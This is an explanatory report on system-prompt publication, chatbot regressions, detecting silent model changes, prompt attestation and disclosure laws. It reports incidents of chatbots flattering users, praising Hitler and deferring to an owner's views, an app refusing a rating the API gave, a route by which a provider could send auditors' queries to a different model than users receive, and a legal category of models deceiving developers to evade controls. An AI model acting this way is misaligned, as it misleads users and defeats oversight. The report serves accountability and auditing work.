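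Lawyers have so far made the most use of the published text. Berger Montague quoted another passage, from the Grok 4.1 file, that by default placed no restrictions on adult sexual content, and argued that xAI had programmed Grok to produce any such content on request. This argument reads a lot into a sentence that doesn't mention real people. The complaint's stronger point is that xAI's published safety instructions did not tell Grok to avoid deepfakes of women. A reader could have noticed this in November and asked what would stop Grok from making them. In March 2026, Lieff Cabraser (2026), a firm representing three victims, cited the wording about age in a second class action.

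Berger Montague could quote xAI's prompts directly but had to rely on news reports for what OpenAI and Google tell their models. Publishing the prompts gave xAI's critics evidence they lacked against its competitors, although it had not given anyone an early warning.

### The incidents compared

The table lists the main incidents at the three companies. "Text" means that someone first noticed the problem by reading the chatbot's instructions, and "behavior" means that someone first noticed it in the chatbot's output. Times are counted from when the change began, as far as that is known.

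| Incident | First alert | Who noticed | How long it took | Did public text help to trace the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores critics of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Text | X users | Unknown | Yes, but the text was Grok's readable prompt, not an official copy |
| GPT-4o becomes sycophantic, April 2025 | Behavior | Some testers before launch, then users and OpenAI | About 3 days after launch | No |
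| Grok brings up "white genocide", May 2025 | Behavior | X users and reporters | Hours | No, xAI had published none |
| o4-mini update, June 2025 | Behavior | OpenAI's monitoring | Under a week | No |
| Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | Behavior | X users and xAI | Under a day | Doubtful, as xAI blamed unpublished lines |
| Grok 4 looks up Musk's views, July 2025 | Behavior | Users | Days | Partly, as the published prompt contained no such order |
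| Faults in Claude's serving software, 2025 | Behavior | Users | Weeks | No |
| Claude turns cold in long chats, autumn 2025 | Behavior | Users | Unknown | Partly, as Anthropic confirmed that it used reminders |
| ChatGPT reroutes distressed users, autumn 2025 | Company notice | OpenAI | Unknown | Yes, the notice explained the routing |
| Goblins in ChatGPT and Codex, from November 2025 | Behavior | Users and OpenAI staff | Under 3 weeks, and over 5 months for the prompt line | Partly, by revealing the patch |
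| Grok's sexualized images, from December 2025 | Behavior | X users and researchers | Days | Weakly, as nobody has tested the wording's effect |
| ChatGPT thinks for less time, January 2026 | Company notice | OpenAI | 25 days | Yes, the late release note |
| Claude Code gets worse, March–April 2026 | Behavior | Users | Days for the first change | Only for the reasoning setting |
| Claude tells people to sleep, by May 2026 | Behavior | Users | Unknown | No |
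| Fable 5 regresses on self-harm, 2026 | Behavior | Anthropic | Unknown | The system card did, the prompt pages did not |
| Fable 5.1 loses its rules on dependence, September 2026 | Text | Willison's automated comparison | About a day | No known harm to trace |
| GPT-6 flatters free users, October 2026 | Behavior | OpenAI does not say | Up to 3 weeks | No |

In two of the 17 incidents, the first alert came from the text of a prompt. xAI had not officially published the instructions in one of them, and nobody has shown that Claude's behavior got worse in the other. The table therefore contains no confirmed case of outsiders first learning about a harmful change from an officially published prompt.

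The closest case is from July 2025, when the published prompt gave users a real warning about the direction in which xAI was pushing Grok. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports their complaints. But these users could also see Grok's answers, and xAI later blamed unpublished lines for the antisemitic posts.

Reading a prompt can also expose a worrying design that is deliberate rather than a regression. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes instructions, left exposed on Grok's website, for a persona that xAI told to be a "crazy conspiracist". Anyone could judge that choice from the text without testing the chatbot.

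The count is low partly because outsiders had little to read. Neither ChatGPT's prompts nor Claude Code's were public, and several of the faults were in training or software. So the table is better evidence that companies published too little of the relevant text than that readers are bad at spotting harmful changes.

The table also leaves out every change that nobody noticed, and the incidents it includes tend to be easy to see. Goblins are strange enough to notice, and @grok posts its mistakes in public. If a chatbot began giving slightly worse advice about debt in private conversations, each user would see only a few answers and might find them reasonable. Leaving out undiscovered changes also makes detection look faster than it is, because the table can't include how long they have gone unnoticed.

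Several incidents are listed only because a company disclosed its own mistake. Without OpenAI's notices, outsiders might never have learned of the o4-mini update or the accidental cut in thinking time. A company that fixed such problems silently would have a shorter list, so incident counts are a poor measure of which company is safest.

Publicity may also prevent harmful changes, which the table cannot show either. An employee who expects critics to read a new line may soften it or leave it out. That would be a benefit even if no reader ever found anything wrong. But publicity did not stop someone at xAI from adding the February 2025 instruction to a prompt that users could read, or the company from posting the permissive wording that its critics later quoted.

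Publicity might also lead a company to move an awkward line into an unpublished part of the prompt. Claude's leaked rule against admitting copyright infringement was in the unpublished web search instructions, but a copyright rule naturally belongs there, so its location doesn't prove that Anthropic was hiding it. To measure deterrence, researchers would need a company's complete prompts from before and after it began publishing them, including the lines it considered and rejected.

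## Can outsiders find a change, or verify a prompt, by testing the chatbot?

Outsiders can detect quite small changes in a chatbot by testing it, if someone collected answers before the change. Tests seldom reveal the cause, although a published prompt can help identify it. Confirming that a published prompt is the one in use is much harder, and outsiders have no reliable way to do so for the main chat apps.

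### How many answers a test needs

A tester who suspects that an update has made a chatbot more sycophantic needs to ask the old and new versions the same set of questions, such as requests for feedback on bad business plans, and collect many answers from each. The tester then scores every answer by the same rule, compares how often each version was sycophantic, and works out whether chance could explain the difference.

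The smaller the change, the more answers this takes. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when there was none, and want an 80% chance of catching a real one. Statisticians call this a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. If p₁ is the old rate of sycophantic answers and p₂ is the new rate, each version must supply approximately this many answers:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

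The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the part in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211 and the squared difference is 0.0009, which gives about 1,060 answers per version. A rise from 5% to 20% needs about 70 per version.

Rare habits take far more work to detect. ChatGPT's use of "goblin", for example, rose by 175% from an undisclosed rate. If 0.1% of answers contained the word at first, 0.275% would have contained it afterwards, and a tester would have needed about 9,600 answers per version to detect the increase. OpenAI has many more answers than that to search, but few outsiders do.

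Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Someone who tests the chatbot daily at the 5% significance level will get about 18 false alarms a year, even if the chatbot never changes. A stricter threshold reduces that number but requires more answers to detect the same change.

The bigger practical problem is getting answers from the old version, because nobody can ask it more questions once the company has replaced it in the app. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes that developers share the work through "community-run LLM observatories", which would routinely collect text from the main models.

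The old and new scores must also come from the same test. In April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs an AI benchmark, reported that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to *Mystery solved* (2026), a repost of a news article, some researchers objected that the two tests differed in scope. Claude Code was performing worse at the time, but comparing scores from different tests is poor evidence of that.

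### Silent changes in model APIs

Researchers have developed much cheaper tests for APIs. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that can run hourly for about 14 cents a year on a model priced like GPT-4.1.

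One test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely each of the top candidates for that token was. These numbers fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the test compares their averages over two batches of requests. It then shuffles the requests between the batches many times. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the original one, the model has probably changed. In controlled experiments, the test could detect a single step of extra training.

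The researchers checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. They suspected one change among xAI's 14 endpoints, in Grok 4, and none among OpenAI's 19. The researchers flagged only large shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones. When they asked some of the providers about suspected changes, two hosting companies declined to give details, and xAI and another host did not reply.

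*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 23% of the endpoints accessible through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, returned log probabilities. It also reports that Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that needs only the text of the reply. At the lowest setting for randomness, a model usually gives the same first word every time, but for some inputs two words are almost equally likely and either can appear. Testers find such inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make one of the two words more likely, and the other stops appearing.

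The team then checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, using up to five of these inputs and three replies to each. With so few replies, two equally likely words will produce the same word all three times in a quarter of cases, so the team averaged across inputs and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. It found eight, one of which matched a public changelog where the hosting company Together AI reported redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

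Both tests are good at detecting a change, but neither can identify its cause. Retraining, new serving software and an edited system prompt can all trigger them, and so can a change that improves the model. To find out whether the model now behaves worse, a tester still needs the larger samples described above.

Some related research tries to detect companies secretly substituting a cheaper model, but its methods can miss harmful prompt changes. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes substitution from legitimate differences in settings, including default system prompts. Legitimate differences tend to shift all the answers together, whereas substituting a cheaper model for some requests produces a few very unusual answers. A test designed to ignore shifts across all the answers would probably also miss a harmful prompt edit that affected every answer.

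Tests that use whole answers can miss a change in the model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed copy, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest company could recognize an auditor's questions and send them to the genuine model. Testers can make their questions harder to recognize by asking ones that resemble ordinary use.

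### When the app and the API disagree

These researchers monitored APIs, but most people use chatbots through apps. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) tested both APIs and apps, typing the questions into the apps by hand. They asked chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument that misuses evolutionary biology. They also asked about one well-established claim and one refuted claim, and every chatbot rated both sensibly.

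Between 27 October and 3 November 2025, Grok 4's ratings of the ethnonationalist argument in the web app ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. By 8–11 November they had settled at an average of 71. Through the API, Grok 4's average stayed at about 25, so anyone monitoring only the API would have missed the change.

Scarso and colleagues call this a silent patch and note that on 7 November Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts. Another plausible explanation is xAI's silent rollout of Grok 4.1 from 1 to 14 November. Later that month, Scarso and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast rated the argument about 75 through the API and 72 in the app, close to the app's new average. So xAI may have changed the model rather than the prompt, but we can't tell which from the ratings.

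Results from the app and the API also differed for other models. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the argument in all 15 runs in the app, but rated it 25 every time through the API. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API, but answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs in the app. Fifteen runs were enough to detect differences this large, but would almost certainly miss a rise in sycophancy from 5% to 8%.

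### The Claude Code session logs

Users can also look for changes in records of their own work. The best-known example is a complaint that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed on GitHub in early April 2026, during Claude Code's decline. Ben Vanik analyzed the data, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). Claude wrote the full report from Vanik's data. The report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April.

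The main finding is that Claude was reading much less code before changing it. It read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. These are good measures because a program can count them without anyone judging the quality of the code, and because a model that edits unread files is more likely to break something.

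The report is less reliable about the cause. It links the decline to shallower thinking and notes that Anthropic began hiding Claude's thinking from users in early March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the thinking changed only the display. He named two other changes that would have affected how long Claude thought. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude began setting the length of its own thinking. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting.

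Anthropic's postmortem later listed the March change as a cause of the decline, but not the February one. Vanik's data fit the February change better, since the ratio of reads to edits fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the week after. But users had also just received a new model, which might read less for reasons unrelated to that change.

The user's work was also changing, and some tasks need much more reading than others. According to Vanik's report, the user ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more in early March, across more projects. The ratio had already dropped from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, before either of Cherny's changes.

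In the report, a script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. This striking difference may mean very little, because Vanik added each phrase in response to a specific incident and the script may not have existed during the good period.

Even so, Anthropic answered the complaint publicly and gave dates for two changes. It gave its full explanation on 23 April, about seven weeks after lowering the default, as a software executive pointed out to LeadDev.

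### Rerunning old and new prompts

A published prompt allows a much better experiment. Claude's API doesn't apply the chat app's prompt, so a tester can supply any version of it. The tester asks one model the same questions with the old prompt and the new one, alternating between them so that any unannounced change to the model affects both equally. Because only the prompt differs, a difference in the answers too large for chance must come from the prompt. The tester can find the responsible line by restoring or removing one line at a time, as Anthropic did when it traced part of Claude Code's decline to a length limit.

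The prompts for Opus 5 suit this kind of test because Anthropic revised them in November 2026 without renaming the model. A tester could ask Claude the same set of questions about voting under each version and count how often it names a candidate. With 1,060 answers per version, the test could detect a rise from 5% to 8% in the share of answers that name one.

If the prompt and the model change together, the tester needs to try each model with each prompt. For example, Fable 5.1's prompt lacks the old rules against encouraging dependence. A tester could run Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under both prompts and count how often each invites the user to keep talking. If both models do so more often under the new prompt, deleting the rules probably had an effect. If Fable 5.1 does so more often than Fable 5 under either prompt, training is the likelier cause. This test works only while Anthropic offers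 both models through its API.

The same method could help explain why Opus 4.1 refused in the app. A tester could add the model's published prompt through the API. If the model also refused there, the prompt would be enough to explain the refusal. If it still answered 25, the cause would probably be an unpublished block or something else in the app.

Unpublished parts of the prompt seriously limit these tests. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared the official prompts of five Claude models with leaked versions. The official texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. If the leaks are roughly accurate, someone who reruns a published prompt is testing about 15% of the text that the app can send. The rest is mostly tool instructions, but a line there could change how the model responds to a published rule.

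Grok testers also have to account for the text that xAI places before developers' instructions. If the company has only retrained the model, there is no new prompt to test. In November 2025 the method could not be used on the flagship chatbots of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta because, according to the Future of Life Institute, none of these companies published their system prompts.

Nobody seems to have published a full test of this kind on Grok's or Claude's prompts. Willison has come closest, by restoring an old riddle instruction to Claude Sonnet 4 and by trying one example from Fable 5.1's prompt in the app. Both were quick checks with too few answers to measure a rate. Patsakis and colleagues studied only the prompts' text and left for future research whether differences between prompts predict behavior. Outsiders have had dated versions of Claude's prompts for more than two years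 but have barely used them for such tests.

### Is the published prompt the one in use?

Asking the chatbot for its prompt is unreliable, as the dispute over Grok 4 Heavy showed. A company can also influence what the model says about itself. When Cai and colleagues used the system prompt to tell three models that they were Llama, made by Meta, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

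Leaked copies are somewhat better evidence, but their origins are usually unclear. Patsakis and colleagues collected 407 prompts from four public collections, and only 31 were official. Of the 407, 341 had no near-identical copy in the other collections. In four of the five pairs of leaked and official Claude prompts, the leaked file reproduced between 76% and 94% of the official text word for word, but for Sonnet 4.6 it reproduced only 38%. Even a close match is weak confirmation, since anyone faking a leak could start from the official page.

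Leaked prompts are especially poor evidence of change. Consecutive leaked Claude prompts differed by an average of about 15,000 added or removed words, compared with about 1,300 to 1,400 for Anthropic's official versions. Much of that gap may reflect which tools were on and how much text the leaker captured.

Companies could offer better evidence themselves.

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Used for a major chatbot's prompt? |
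|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic publication | The public file matches the company's official file, if the system works as described | Text that other software adds later | Apparently not |
| Signed public log | Which prompt the company said it was using, and when | Whether the company told the truth | Apparently not |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and files a machine loaded | Anything outside the files that the chip checked | Apparently not |

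Automatic publication, which Willison urged xAI to adopt, is the easiest option to introduce. OpenAI's Codex and xAI's Grok Build offer something close to this, because people can inspect their prompts in the tools' published code, but neither is a chat app.

A signed log would make a company's statements harder to alter later. The company would compute a hash of each prompt, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the prompt does. It would sign the hash with a secret key and add it to a public list that outsiders can copy. Nobody could then backdate an entry or remove one unnoticed. The company could also attach a signed receipt to each answer, containing the hash of the prompt used to produce it. If a receipt later proved false, users would have lasting evidence against the company.

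*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a format for signed receipts about AI decisions. It is a company's draft, not an agreed standard. The receipts would let anyone verify what the holder of the signing key claimed, but not whether the claim is true.

Hardware attestation requires less trust in the company. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the main steps. A program starts in an isolated part of a computer called an enclave, and the hardware computes a hash of it. The hardware then signs a certificate containing that hash and a fingerprint of the question and answer. A user checks the signature and compares the program's hash with the one expected from its public source code. The user still has to trust the hardware maker and, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing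 the Model* (2026) notes, needs an up-to-date list of approved software.

A hardware certificate could verify a chatbot's prompt only if it covered the core prompt, the extra blocks and the code that combines them. In the Proof-of-Guardrail system, the hardware measures a safety filter at startup and a developer's agent loads afterwards, so the certificate doesn't cover the agent. A chatbot company that left a similar gap could add a line to the prompt without changing the certificate. If the company closed the gap and the certificate also covered the model's weights, outsiders could detect when the company retrained the model without changing its name.

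Researchers have built parts of such a system. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the hash of an agent's system prompt with that of an approved version before the model runs, but only in a simulation and without a signed certificate. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) combines a certified model server with a certified public record in a working prototype.

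Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using enclaves. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model with and without one. With 64 simultaneous requests, the enclave reduced total output by less than 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. They think getting companies to adopt the technology is a bigger barrier. A chatbot company would have to publish the code and prompts that it certifies, or let an auditor inspect them in private.

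Some smaller companies offer certified access to models. OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* page lets users check in a browser that an answer came from a particular enclave. Phala issues a receipt for each response but warns that ordinary software does not check it, so customers must install a special program. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear to offer anything similar for their chatbots' prompts.

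## What do ratings and laws require companies to disclose?

Outsiders can't verify a chatbot's prompt on their own, but raters can press companies to publish prompts and governments can demand them. So far, neither reliably checks that the prompt a company provides is the one in use. The EU's rules call for companies to give their prompts to a regulator privately. In the United States, federal agencies may ask for prompts when they buy a chatbot, and two state laws on AI incidents would not cover most regressions.

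### The AI Safety Index

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that two of the seven companies it examined, Anthropic and xAI, published their system prompts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not, nor did DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI for their own chat services, although anyone who downloaded those three companies' models could choose the prompt. The institute added Alibaba Cloud to the comparison in its Winter 2025 edition and Mistral in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither company published its prompts, and none of the other five had started to.

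The institute considers a company fully transparent only if it releases the exact prompts in use, keeps a history of versions, and explains the main design decisions. Anthropic falls short because it doesn't explain its edits. The institute also notes, citing Willison, that Anthropic's published text leaves out the instructions for Claude's tools.

The institute was much too generous to xAI. In July 2026 it still wrote that the company "regularly releases" the full text of Grok's prompts, although it had collected evidence until 3 June, more than six months after xAI last updated its repository. The entry is marked "Last updated: December 2025". If that date refers to the repository, it doesn't match the November date on GitHub. If it refers to the entry itself, the institute may not have looked at the repository again. The entry describes the prompt edits of February and May 2025 but leaves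 out the best available evidence on whether the published files were complete, which is the failure of July 2025 that xAI blamed on lines that did not appear in its published prompts.

The institute relies on material such as model documentation and companies' transparency pages for this indicator. It doesn't report testing whether a published prompt is in use, so a company can get credit for a file that is incomplete or out of date.

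Publishing prompts may do little to raise a company's grade, so a company that wants a better one could reasonably work on something else first. The institute's seven expert reviewers give one grade for information sharing, which covers the prompt indicator and nine others, and each reviewer decides how to weight them. In 2026 xAI got a D, the same as Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud, which publish no prompts. OpenAI, which also publishes none, got a B-.

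### Prompts for the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models. They can comply by following a Code of Practice, which is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, regulators presume that companies that sign and follow the Code comply with the Act.

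Under Measure 7.1 of the Code's safety chapter, a company must include "the system prompt" in its Model Report. The company must also describe the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank them, and the topics it should refuse. The company sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but Measure 7.1 does not require the company to publish the report.

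Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the Code, and Meta has declined, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore agreed to give a regulator the prompts they keep from the public. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Measure 7.1, so it should still be sending prompts to the AI Office even though it has stopped posting them on GitHub.

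A company can run the same model with several prompts, and Measure 7.1 doesn't specify which ones it must provide. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) argues that a company must provide the prompts for all its own products that use the model, because otherwise the AI Office couldn't judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Chan points out that Grok 4's chat prompt included an instruction to be nonpartisan when a user demanded a one-sided answer to a political question, but its API prompt did not.

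A company could object that the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) concerns models that pose systemic risk "and not AI systems". Chan answers that the chapter also tells companies to consider the software around a model, because that software can affect whether safeguards work. If that argument fails, Chan thinks the AI Office could probably request the prompts under a separate measure on documentation. Chan's reading is sensible, but it is one researcher's view and doesn't bind the AI Office or the companies.

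Chan also argues that the submitted prompts must match those in use. To check this, Chan suggests that the AI Office could ask companies whether their prompts are up to date, compare the prompts with leaked copies, or request records of how companies prevent unauthorized edits. Chan acknowledges that leaked copies are weak evidence. The records would be more useful because they would cover safeguards that outsiders cannot see, and because xAI's failures in May and July 2025 both began with changes that its reviews did not stop.

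Measure 7.1 sets no deadline for reporting later edits to a system prompt. Anthropic published three versions of Opus 5's prompt in less than four months, so a prompt in a Model Report could go out of date quickly. The Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and recall them were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The Code has firmer deadlines for serious incidents. Signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve it. They must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Like a postmortem, the reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. Companies must keep the records for at least five years. A slight rise in flattery would probably not count as a serious incident.

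### US government contracts

Companies can disclose a system prompt to help comply with President Trump's July 2025 executive order on AI purchasing, but they don't have to. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show that they are open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, a specification, test results or other documents.

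The White House budget office turned the executive order into guidance in December 2025. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: a usage policy, a model card or similar summary, resources for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. System prompts are on a second, optional list. An agency may ask for them if it needs more information, especially about how the model responds when reliable facts are missing or in dispute. The vendor shows the prompt to the agency, which the guidance doesn't tell to publish it. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and, under the executive order, charge the vendor for the cost of shutting the system down. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

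The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts for agencies across the government, went further in a draft clause of June 2026. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, a contractor would have to give 30 days' notice before materially changing a model. It would also have to report within seven days any change it found had materially weakened safeguards, increased bias, or made answers worse or less truthful. Each notice would have to describe the change, its limitations and drawbacks, and any way to reverse it.

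These terms resemble what OpenAI promised ChatGPT users after the GPT-4o rollback, including a list of limitations, which OpenAI stopped providing after about six weeks. If a government contractor broke these terms, the agency could suspend the system or end the contract, and the contractor might owe shutdown costs up to a cap.

The deadlines would have helped in some incidents at OpenAI but not others. When OpenAI cut ChatGPT's thinking time in January 2026, it took 25 days to tell users. A seven-day rule would have required a much earlier notice, if OpenAI agreed that the cut made answers materially worse. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o after four days, so a notice on the seventh day would have come too late. The 30-day rule might not have applied either, because companies would judge for themselves whether a change was material, and OpenAI wrongly thought this update was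 fairly subtle.

The draft's best feature is letting the government test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety without telling the contractor which questions it used. That would make it harder for a company to prepare special answers for the test. The draft also explicitly forbids contractors to use system prompts to build in partisan judgments. But contractors would not have to disclose trade secrets, and a company might claim that its system prompt is one.

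GSA issued the clause on 1 October 2026 for immediate use in contracts, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It was due to take effect on 19 October, with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The terms in force may therefore be weaker than the June draft. Even the draft excluded products in which the language model is incidental, and it required contractors to notify only the government, not people who use the same company's chatbot at home.

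### State laws and the attorneys general

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which sounds as if it might cover a badly behaved chatbot. The Future of Life Institute lists the four events that count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
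- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The sycophantic GPT-4o does not clearly fit any of these. It was doing what its training had rewarded, though a lawyer might argue that a chatbot that encouraged a suicide was out of control. xAI's unauthorized edit of May 2025 doesn't fit either, because the employee changed the prompt and not the weights, and nobody reported an injury. Neither law would have required a report on Grok's praise of Hitler or Claude Code's decline.

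Developers must report qualifying events within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

State attorneys general have asked companies for much more. On 9 December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, about sycophantic and delusional answers. The Attorneys General (2025) linked chatbots to several deaths and made 16 requests. They asked companies to test for sycophancy before release, publish the results, and recall products they could not fix. They also asked companies to log incidents publicly, notify users who had received potentially harmful answers, and publish the specific changes they made to training data, fine-tuning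 and tests.

These requests suit the GPT-4o incident better than publishing prompts would, because the fault was in training. The attorneys general did not ask for system prompts. OpenAI's postmortem evidently helped them. They cited it, and their definition of sycophancy includes "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", which closely follows OpenAI's description of the April model. Other companies might conclude that a frank postmortem can be used against them.

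The letter has no legal force of its own. The attorneys general asked companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026 and warned that failing to add safeguards might break existing laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy. To penalize a company, a state would have to sue and prove a violation of one of those laws. OpenAI's later note on GPT-6's flattery does not meet the letter's standard because it doesn't describe any change to training or tests. OpenAI could argue that mild flattery was not harmful enough for the standard to apply.

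The table compares these demands as they apply to prompts and regressions.

| Rating or rule | Who sees the disclosure | How soon | Is accuracy checked? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | The public | No deadline | Only against public documents | Possibly a lower grade |
| EU Code, Measure 7.1 | The AI Office | In the Model Report, with no deadline in the measure for later edits | The AI Office can request records | The Commission can recall a model |
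| White House guidance | The buying agency, if it asks | Before a purchase | By the agency, with help from users' complaints | Loss of the contract and shutdown costs |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | The government's contracting officer | 30 days before a planned change, or 7 days after finding a harmful one | By undisclosed government tests | Suspension, loss of the contract and capped costs |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | State authorities, for critical incidents only | 15 days or 72 hours | Most regressions fall outside the laws | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation |
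| Attorneys general's letter | The public and affected users | Within 24 hours for high-risk answers, as an example | By independent auditors | None without a successful lawsuit |

### A regulator or the public?

A regulator can see text that a company has good reasons to keep private. Anthropic could show the AI Office how Claude recognizes child-safety problems without teaching the public to get around its rules. It could also hand over its tool instructions and long-chat reminders. These unpublished parts may make up most of what Claude receives. Unlike readers of a GitHub page, a regulator can also demand records of who approved an edit and punish a company that lies.

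Private disclosure requirements can also cover companies that would not publish their prompts. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's prompts through three editions of the AI Safety Index, but it signed a code that requires it to give them to the AI Office.

However, a regulator may not look for the problems that users care about. The Code's safety chapter deals with systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model. An official checking ChatGPT's prompt for those risks could easily miss a line that makes the chatbot more flattering. Users who notice strange answers could not check the prompt themselves, and researchers could not rerun the old and new prompts to find the cause. Readers of Codex's public files found the rule about goblins within five days of GPT-5.5's release, and a few officials with many models to supervise would probably have taken longer.

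A government could also use what companies disclose to it to influence a chatbot's opinions. Trump's order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas". An agency that reads a vendor's prompt under that order could press the vendor to change how the model discusses race, and the public might never find out. The same could happen under a government with the opposite views. If the prompt were public, readers could at least see the new wording.

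Companies could publish the core prompt and give the regulator everything else. They could also publish a hash of the private text. If the hash changed, outsiders would know that the hidden instructions had changed and could ask the regulator to look. The regulator could check that the text it received produced the published hash.

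## Is publication mainly a way to repair reputation?

Neither the EU's Code nor the US rules require companies to publish their chatbots' prompts, so companies that publish them do so by choice. Their reasons affect what outsiders can expect them to disclose. A company that publishes to win back trust has little reason to continue once people stop paying attention, or to include text that would embarrass it.

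### The companies' stated reasons

xAI said openly that it wanted people to trust Grok again. In its May 2025 statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, it promised to publish Grok's prompts and hoped that this would "strengthen your trust" in the chatbot. OpenAI gave a more practical reason for its own promises. Explaining the limitations of each update, it said, would help users "understand the good and the bad".

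Anthropic had no scandal to recover from when it decided to publish its system prompts. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* notes that Alex Albert gave no reason for publishing them when he announced the plan in August 2024. But according to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, the company said that publication would help developers and the public understand how its models work.

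Observers suggested a commercial motive. Alastair Paterson, head of the data protection firm Harmonic Security, told ITPro that Anthropic seemed to want to look "more-open" than OpenAI and Google, and called publishing the prompts a direct challenge to OpenAI. Slashdot's *Anthropic Publishes the 'System Prompts' That Make Claude Tick* quotes TechCrunch's description of Anthropic's continued effort "to paint itself as a more ethical, transparent AI vendor". TechCrunch also thought Anthropic was pressuring competitors to publish, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic Publishes Claude Prompts, Sharing How AI ‘Thinks’*. The pressure has had little effect, since OpenAI and Google still keep their chatbots' prompts private.

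### The skeptical case

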